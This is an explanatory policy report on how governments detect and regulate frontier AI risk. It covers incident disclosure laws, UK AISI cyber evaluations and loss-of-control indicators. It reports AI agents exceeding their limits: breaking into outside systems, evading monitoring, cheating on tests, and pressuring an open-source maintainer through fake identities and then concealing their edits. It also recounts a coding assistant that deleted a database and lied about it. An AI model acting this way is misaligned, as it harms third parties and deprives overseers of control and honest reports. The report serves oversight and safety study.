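TrojAI has ended. Reese and colleagues thought it ended too soon, but expected other programs at IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to continue the work. DARPA had already announced two related programs. SABER attacks AI systems meant for the battlefield to find their weaknesses, and AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. Both are mainly about whether soldiers can rely on AI.

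### A slow start for BENGAL

IARPA's next program deals directly with language models. Its call for proposals, IARPA's *BENGAL BAA* (2023), asked for tools that would examine these models much as antivirus software scans a computer. The name stands for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, and it covers three problems:

- Hallucinations. Contractors are to detect and reduce false or unsupported statements without making the model less useful.
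- Leaks of sensitive information. A user might combine harmless facts to work out a secret, so the contractors will also study how to make a model forget what it shouldn't know.
- Unreliable sources. Contractors want models to judge the quality and motives of a source, and to extract useful facts from biased or incomplete material.

According to IARPA's *BENGAL* page, the contractors are IBM and four universities, and Los Alamos National Laboratory will check their work.

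These are sensible problems for an agency that wants to give its analysts chatbots, since an analyst who repeats a source invented by a model could mislead a president. IARPA also mentions identifying harmful uses of language models by others, but none of the three topics covers whether a model could help build a biological weapon or would resist human control.

The schedule is a bigger weakness. Proposals were due in February 2024. In 2025 IARPA's director, Rick Muller, said the agency had chosen the contractors, according to MeriTalk. The two-year program began in 2026, at least 22 months after the deadline, and in that time reasoning models and AI agents became common. IARPA is right to take time over difficult research, but it can't easily warn anyone about a new model on this timetable.

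### Guidance from the NSA

The NSA's AI Security Center publishes advice on using AI safely. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners issued guidance on protecting the data that organizations use to train and run AI systems. A year later the center published advice on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) summarizes that advice.

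In December 2025 the NSA also joined other agencies in advising on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power plants. In April 2026 the NSA (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency and others issued guidance on AI agents.

This work is advice for people who already plan to use AI, not research into how dangerous a particular model is. It is still useful, and an electricity company probably needs a checklist more than a paper on a model's internal activity.

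The NSA is reorganizing. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that one of the five centers would be devoted to AI and that the reorganization's general aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. The AI Security Center began as part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to The Blaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration*, and in September it was unclear what would happen to the Collaboration Center. The reorganization was due to begin in October, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, and to finish in January 2027.

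Other agencies are reorganizing mainly to use AI themselves. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a new CIA office that gives technology companies a single point of contact. The office should help the CIA buy better tools, and it might also bring the agency closer to people who understand the models, although nobody has given it that job.

The NSA could build a research team quickly if it chose to. Prensa Libre's *NSA prepara su mayor reestructuración interna en al menos una década* reports that the agency is believed to employ more than 30,000 people. One in a thousand of them would make a team of 30, slightly more than CAISI's whole budget could pay for.

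### Secrecy, product safety and independence

The NSA may already have such a team. It leads the government in testing AI models' cyber abilities, but its tests are classified, so they wouldn't appear in a count of publications.

Secrecy isn't evidence of hidden achievements, though, and in August 2026 the agency was still asking for access to all AI models. IARPA ran TrojAI openly because it wanted help from researchers around the world, and an agency that needs their help with small models probably needs it with frontier models too.

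Counts of safety work also favor the companies. Several of the ten faults in the automated research study are ones a company would want to fix just to sell its product, since customers don't want to pay for a chatbot that invents facts or leaks private information. A company could reasonably count everyone who works on these problems as safety staff, but this would make its team look much larger than a government team that studies only weapons and loss of control.

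The government also counts work it needs for itself as safety research. BENGAL's work on hallucinations, for example, is partly quality control for analysts. A fair comparison would exclude work that an organization needs for its own products or staff and count only research on dangers to everyone else. Both totals would shrink, and the companies would probably still be ahead because they have the frontier models.

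It's also hard to decide whether some work counts as government or private. IARPA's money went to universities and companies. NIST, which houses CAISI, helped run TrojAI's tests. A university researcher helped write Anthropic's paper on automated research. If a government pays IBM to study language models, the result could count as either.

Even a perfect count would not measure independence. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's risk report and found a serious flaw in the survey on which the company's conclusion relied. Anthropic cannot give the public that kind of check by publishing more papers on its own models. A small government team that can publish unwelcome results may therefore be more valuable than it appears judging by its output alone, which makes CAISI's silence since June especially damaging.

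The evidence supports the claim that companies are ahead of American intelligence agencies in published research on frontier models. Anthropic's researchers have examined the internal activity of Claude and changed how an unfinished version of it behaves, while TrojAI's work stopped at models with seven billion parameters and BENGAL has only just begun. The figures don't show that companies spend more on AI safety than governments do, because they include neither company safety budgets nor classified spending. They also don't show whether any one company does more safety work than UK AISI, which started with far more money than CAISI and has contributed to alignment research itself.

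## What governments can see inside the companies

A company that does most of the research may not be the first to learn of a danger. In the AI incidents of 2026, either the developer or the victim noticed first. No government has said that it noticed first, even in a case where the computers involved belonged to a government.

The developers were often late too. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find out that one of its models had got into an Australian government website, and another four weeks to tell the government.

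### Models that never leave the company

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before any release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before the public can use them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to hold back another model for months. That model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

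Companies use some of this time for safety testing. They also have a commercial reason to wait, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't buy it. By 2025 Google's engineers had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. The commentary predicted that the gap between internal and public models could widen, and that companies might never release some of their most capable systems.

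A model used only inside the company can still do harm. It may have access to the company's code and to the computers that train other models, so any faults it has could spread to later models. Staff may also run it with weaker safeguards to find out what it can do.

OpenAI's two best-documented incidents both involved models of this kind. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The model that got into the Australian site was also experimental and internal. OpenAI was still training and testing these models, so the danger can begin before internal deployment. The June executive order's voluntary 30-day window would not have covered either model.

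The commentary recommended that the US government require companies to disclose their most capable internal systems and how they use them, and that CAISI test models earlier. Earlier disclosure would also give network defenders more time to prepare.

### Who noticed, and when

The table covers incidents in which a company's models got into other people's systems during testing or training. A dash marks a missing date.

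| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company knew | When the victim knew | When a government was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 11 September, when staff read OpenAI's email | 10 September, 84 days after the breach |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, after an alert on 27 June | By 16 July, when it disclosed the attack | —; OpenAI told the public on 21 July |
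| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic | —; told the public on 30 July | — | — |
| Outside systems (Meta) | — | Meta | —; told the public by 26 August | — | — |

An OpenAI spokesman said in November that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. That would include Google, but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) names only Anthropic and Meta as having found their own cases.

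In the two OpenAI cases, which have the most complete dates, the company or the victim knew before any government is on record as having been told. This record may be biased, because these cases became public when companies talked about them, and an intelligence agency that spotted a rogue agent on a foreign network might well keep that secret.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked its model to research government spending on medicines. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the model got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

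Services Australia didn't notice the Medicare breach, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to search its old training and test records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, reports that OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.

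Nobody knew for the first 55 days, and OpenAI knew for the next 29 while the victim did not. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Australian government staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA. One of the Five Eyes agencies therefore learned from the victim that an American AI model had broken into a government system, almost three months after it happened. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told on 19 September.

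That day a minister's aide asked whether Services Australia had brought in the institute. The agency's head of information security replied that it hadn't, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. That was a sensible priority for one portal, but it meant that the government's AI specialists, who might have asked whether the model had got into anything else, were among the last to hear.

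OpenAI's models had used the systems of three other Australian public bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), but these cases are less clear. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the information they downloaded seems to have been public. At Victoria's health department, it is uncertain whether the information should have been accessible. A reporting rule has to specify whether companies must report cases like these, or companies will decide for themselves.

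Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised to give notice immediately in future and to review agent testing back to November 2025. He also supported compulsory breach reporting and said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

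If OpenAI had acted that way in August, it would have saved most of the 29 days. Keeping a looser promise, which Australian officials had read about in the news in September, would have saved fewer. Under that promise, OpenAI had six business days to publish incidents that were ready for disclosure and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August was 28 August, 13 days before the email.

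The government was also reluctant to inform the public. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach only in late September, and the detailed timeline came out in November because a senator had requested the documents.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

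Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI noticed it independently. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff saw something odd but didn't realise that the agents had escaped.

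OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. The company's technical report, summarized in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, dates the behavior behind the attack to May. Around the end of that month, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

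The company's monitoring was still failing after the attack. On 19 July, a day before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It deserves some credit for publishing those signals, since the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, might not have. They were asked to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

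The warnings also make it hard to say when OpenAI "knew". One team had seen the agents misbehave about six weeks before the attack, the on-call staff knew two weeks before, and the company identified the culprit a week after. A law that sets a deadline from discovery has to make clear which of these counts as discovery.

### The federal rule that Trump revoked

The United States briefly required AI developers to report on unreleased models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

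In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. It never finalized the rule, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

The duty began when a company developed a model, whether or not it planned a release, so it could have covered OpenAI's prototype. Officials might then have known by early summer that OpenAI had a model unusually good at hacking. They would probably not have heard about the Medicare breach any sooner, because OpenAI hadn't found it when the quarter ended in June and had already sent its email by the end of September.

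### California's threshold

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same measure of computing power as Biden's order. It gives the state two views inside the companies, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026):

- Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
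- Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule in writing.

The public sees very little of this. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). From 2027, the emergency office is to publish a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes names (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025).

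California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls. The state evidently did not think the agents' secret message board met this criterion, though it might seem to.

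Legislators set a high threshold for some incidents. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one amendment to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. Another removed companies' assessments of internal use from the material they must publish and made the summaries confidential.

A high reporting threshold could keep a small state office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but it excludes near misses, the incidents Easterly wants her weekly council to examine. A government can learn as much from an agent that escapes and hurts nobody as from one that causes a disaster.

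A lower threshold alone would have helped only a little. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, a report would have been due on 27 August, 15 days after 12 August and two weeks before OpenAI's email. It would have gone to officials in California, who would have had to tell Australia. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the public a day after tracing the attack, so a deadline that started on 20 July would have changed nothing. If the deadline had started with the alert on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack.

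The quarterly summaries have a different weakness, since a company can include only the dangers it has noticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the summer's events support its complaint.

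The best defense of SB 53 is that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act before they understand AI, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. The law is supposed to help by producing evidence, as companies design their own safety practices and the state checks them. Some contributors to the paper have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, and one now works for California's emergency office.

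This is a reasonable plan, but the law didn't require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California will need to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

OpenAI itself has suggested a useful change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a broader safety bill that the governor vetoed.

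Monitoring, unlike a reporting deadline, could have shortened the 55 days in which nobody knew about the Medicare breach. It would not have been enough at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June but its staff let the test continue. A better law would also specify what a company must do after such an alert, perhaps pausing the test until somebody senior has reviewed it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

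New York's RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, takes effect on 1 January 2027. If it had been in force in 2026, a deadline counted from 12 August would have required a report on the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. A deadline counted from the 27 June alert would have required a report on OpenAI's agents 11 days before they attacked Hugging Face.

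But the staff on call that day didn't think the test needed to stop, so they probably wouldn't have reported a safety incident to the state, however short the deadline. A broader definition of what companies must report would have made more difference. According to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*, New York's bill as it stood in September 2025 required companies to report potential risks of serious harm before any incident.

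Ziosi and her co-authors say SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. If New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set the threshold for incidents as high as California does, they will not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine companies that don't comply. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to it without undue delay.

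The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to tell the Commission about a prototype it never meant to sell. The Commission can still ask about the models OpenAI does sell in Europe, and might learn something from the answers about how the company tests models it doesn't sell there.

### Employees who speak up

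Some of OpenAI's employees knew about the misbehaving agents weeks before any official could have. Having these employees report directly to the government would, in principle, be faster than waiting for the company to file a report.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and it lets those employees sue. But *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) explains that the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, consultants and external auditors, so METR's evaluators at Anthropic probably couldn't rely on it.

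An engineer on call for security incidents might qualify. But the engineer would also have had to believe that agents using a message board posed a danger on the scale the law describes, and OpenAI's staff seem to have underestimated what they were seeing. Whistleblower laws work best when an employee sees a danger and the company ignores it.

Australia might have benefited more. Between 12 August and 10 September, some of OpenAI's staff knew about a breach and the victim did not, and one of them might have thought the company was taking too long. But access to a statistics portal is far below California's threshold, so anyone who went to the authorities would have taken a real risk. California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

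### What a subpoena can get

California has learned more by investigating OpenAI than its reporting law required the company to disclose. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued the company on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had told the public or outside researchers had found.

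*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the state a number but few details. The state's complaint, quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages.

OpenAI says that it has cooperated constructively and that the state is singling it out for an industry-wide problem. No court has tested the allegations. The figure of 80 cases is hard to interpret without details, since some may have been as mild as the failed attempts at the Australian health institute.

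A subpoena is also slow, and a prosecutor has to know what to ask about. Bonta began his investigation two months after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. If neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had disclosed it, he would have had no reason to investigate.

### Warning of an ability before anyone uses it

Incident reports are filed after something has gone wrong. In June 2024, a group of AI policy researchers proposed coordinated disclosure, a system for informing governments about a model's dangerous abilities before anyone has used them.

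They based it on a practice in cybersecurity. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to deal with, because the developer may be unable to remove it and other people may need to prepare. The system would therefore bring in more organizations:

1. A finder, such as a developer, an independent researcher or a government tester, discovers that a model can do something dangerous.
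2. The finder reports this to a coordinator inside the government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.
3. The coordinator decides how serious the report is and passes it to the agencies and companies that can defend against the danger.
4. These defenders prepare for as long as they can before the public learns of the ability.

The proposal covers three abilities: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. In one of its hypothetical examples, a developer finds that an unreleased model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI developers use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it useful for designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the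 tool, but the government can track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

A vague definition of "dangerous" could ruin the system. Companies that fear punishment might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. Others might report too little because they aren't sure the law would protect them. The proposal also assumes that tests for dangerous abilities exist and will improve.

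Coordinated disclosure would not have shortened the Medicare delay, because Australia needed to know about a breach rather than a model's abilities. It might have helped a little with Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so it could have told a coordinator what it expected them to be able to do. The coordinator could then have asked in June how OpenAI was containing the models.

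No government appears to have adopted the whole system. The United States has parts of it in the June executive order's clearinghouse and voluntary tests, but these cover only cybersecurity. No federal office has to receive reports on all three kinds of ability, and no agency has to act on them. The Super Intelligence Force's committee on reporting and response could propose such an office in the report due in February.

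## Whether governments can recognise danger in time

An office that received reports of dangerous AI abilities would still have to judge which reports mattered. OpenAI's own staff looked into an alert about their agents on 27 June and let the test continue, so officials with the same information might not have done better.

The best public evidence comes from UK AISI, because the NSA's tests are classified and CAISI has stopped publishing. In 2026 UK AISI's testers were good at measuring what a new model could do but much worse at predicting what the next one would do. In July they took up to three days to notice that agents in one of their own tests were targeting real people.

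### A simulated attack in 32 steps

At the end of 2025 the institute's findings were fairly reassuring. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the institute's staff had seen early signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and that none of the models they tested had behaved harmfully or spontaneously.

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and UK AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude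 Opus 4.6.

The simulated network was an easy target because nobody was defending it, it lacked much of the security software that real companies use, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. That conclusion is cautious, and a hospital or a town council could act on it.

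In May the testers tried a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the difference between the two versions. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that one before, which is better evidence of a real improvement. This also shows that a government's test can go out of date within weeks, even if the developer doesn't announce a new model.

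UK AISI also tracks how fast these abilities are growing. Its staff give models a set of hacking tasks, each labelled with the time a human expert would need, and work out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February they had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend as well, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

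The revision matters more than it may seem to, because the growth compounds:

growth in one year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

After a year, the tasks would be 2.8 times as long if their length doubled every eight months, and 5.9 times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. A department that planned its defenses using the November estimate would have been badly wrong by February.

The estimates are rough. The testers timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models almost always succeed at those, so the tests can no longer measure how much better these models are. UK AISI also limits the computing power a model can use on each task. The limit makes old and new models easier to compare but understates what the new ones can do.

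These results led UK AISI to start building harder tests with better defenses. It shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that advises businesses on security.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

On 21 July, UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. It defined cheating as breaking a rule or going outside the limits of the test to finish the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model the institute tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time.

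Four days later, agents at UK AISI started taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations outside the institute. The institute was comparing two simulated networks in what it considered a routine exercise, with 122 runs by seven models. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see everything the models could do, and had connected the agents to the open internet so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

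In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. UK AISI's investigators found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

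Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. These percentages therefore shouldn't be treated as typical rates.

On the morning of 28 July, a security monitor flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They told the public seven days later, on 4 August, the same day that another testing organization disclosed similar cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI, by comparison, took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. However, the monitor was a general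 one, not designed to watch the test, and the agents had already been misbehaving since 25 July.

UK AISI took much of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models, and admitted that they hadn't reconsidered this quickly enough. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents under these conditions attacked real targets.

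A government can employ excellent testers and still be slow to act on what they find. UK AISI had just published its own results on cheating, and Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in more than a week earlier. UK AISI's staff had the expertise and the evidence to see the danger, but they still ran the next test under the old rules. OpenAI's staff had made much the same mistake in June.

UK AISI has since started requiring its testers to justify giving an agent internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff also check that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

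### Testing for the same behavior on purpose

The July incident also gave UK AISI an idea for a new test. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, describe how they looked for the same behavior in an OpenAI model before its public release, this time without a connection to the real internet:

1. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios. In each one, an agent faces a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and somebody appears to have left the internet connected by accident.
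2. The agent usually started with a summary of the failed attempts, so the researchers could study the later stages of a long task without running all of it.
3. A second model, usually Claude Opus 5, played the part of every computer, website and person the agent dealt with.
4. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off.
5. Other models graded the results, and people checked the grading.

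GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). However, the researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early tests, Astra took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 after the researchers added a sentence saying that anything they hadn't listed as in scope was out of scope. Much of the problem therefore came from ambiguous instructions, which a company can easily fix. The remaining four cases are more worrying because Astra broke a clear rule.

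In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. The two older models never asked. An official who took requests for permission as a sign of good behaviour would have ranked Astra safest of the three.

The 29.2 per cent figure doesn't show how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke attacks and switched off the filters that might have stopped them. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and Souly and colleagues think this may have driven some of Astra's behavior.

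It is unclear whether the findings affected the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of the model's risks, came out on 3 September, and UK AISI published its results on 28 September. OpenAI did revise the card on 9 September to say that a lack of observed failures in tests doesn't prove a model is reliable. UK AISI advised relying more on secure test environments and monitoring, and less on the model's good behavior.

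The new test also checks for a failure that UK AISI had already seen. A government that prepares only for known failures may not recognise a new kind, and the institute called finding failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

### A test that UK AISI expected to last

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, with help from the NCSC. It had much stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and the designers hadn't planted a way in. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

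GPT-6.2 Astra solved a cybersecurity simulation in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the test to go unsolved for much longer.

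The result, published on 1 December, has important limits. No human defenders were watching the network, and the testers had again switched off OpenAI's filters. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. But he noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

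According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, UK AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, but progress still exceeded them. Because the forecasts have repeatedly been too low, British officials should probably plan for faster progress than UK AISI's central estimate.

The findings at least reached the top of government quickly. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, saw them before a speech on 30 November in which he called for a clear line to keep people in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that he said the world had reached a "tipping point". The public could read the results a day later.

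### What UK AISI could do alone

Some people claim that governments couldn't judge the danger of AI without help from AI companies. UK AISI's work allows a more specific assessment.

If the companies stopped cooperating, the institute would lose its access to unreleased models and its permission to switch off their filters. It would also lose the full record of Astra's reasoning, which showed that the model sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope.

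Testing the public versions of frontier models would be a poor substitute for special access. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with American frontier models, the models' safeguards hindered the work, and it had to use an open-weight Chinese model instead. Government investigators limited to the public versions could easily have the same problem.

If UK AISI could test only open-weight models, it would still have its staff, simulated networks and software. In the summer AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government limited to open-weight models would therefore learn about many dangerous abilities roughly half a year late, when anyone could already download models that had them.

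The claim is therefore right about access but seems wrong about expertise. UK AISI needs the companies to give it early access to new models, but it can interpret the results without their help.

### Indications and warning

Even with a good test result, a minister still has to judge when to raise the alarm. Intelligence agencies have a method for this, called indications and warning, which American analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts agree in advance on the signs of a threat, watch for them, and raise the alert level as they appear.

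Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Kelly had worked for the FBI and the White House's National Security Council. The three distinguish an indicator, which is a sign to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it has appeared. They propose seven indicators:

- Scheming: the model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to do what people want.
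- Manipulation: it exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control.
- Deception: it systematically gives people false beliefs, either by lying or by leaving out something important.
- Self-preservation: it resists shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorized resource acquisition: it obtains access, tools or human help beyond what its operators allowed.
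- Goal misgeneralization: it learns a goal that works in training but causes harm elsewhere. A chatbot trained to please users may learn to agree with everything they say, for example.
- Drift: its good behavior gradually wears away in use.

They had evidence for all seven by February. In one 2025 case, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage and falsely claimed the deletion was irreversible.

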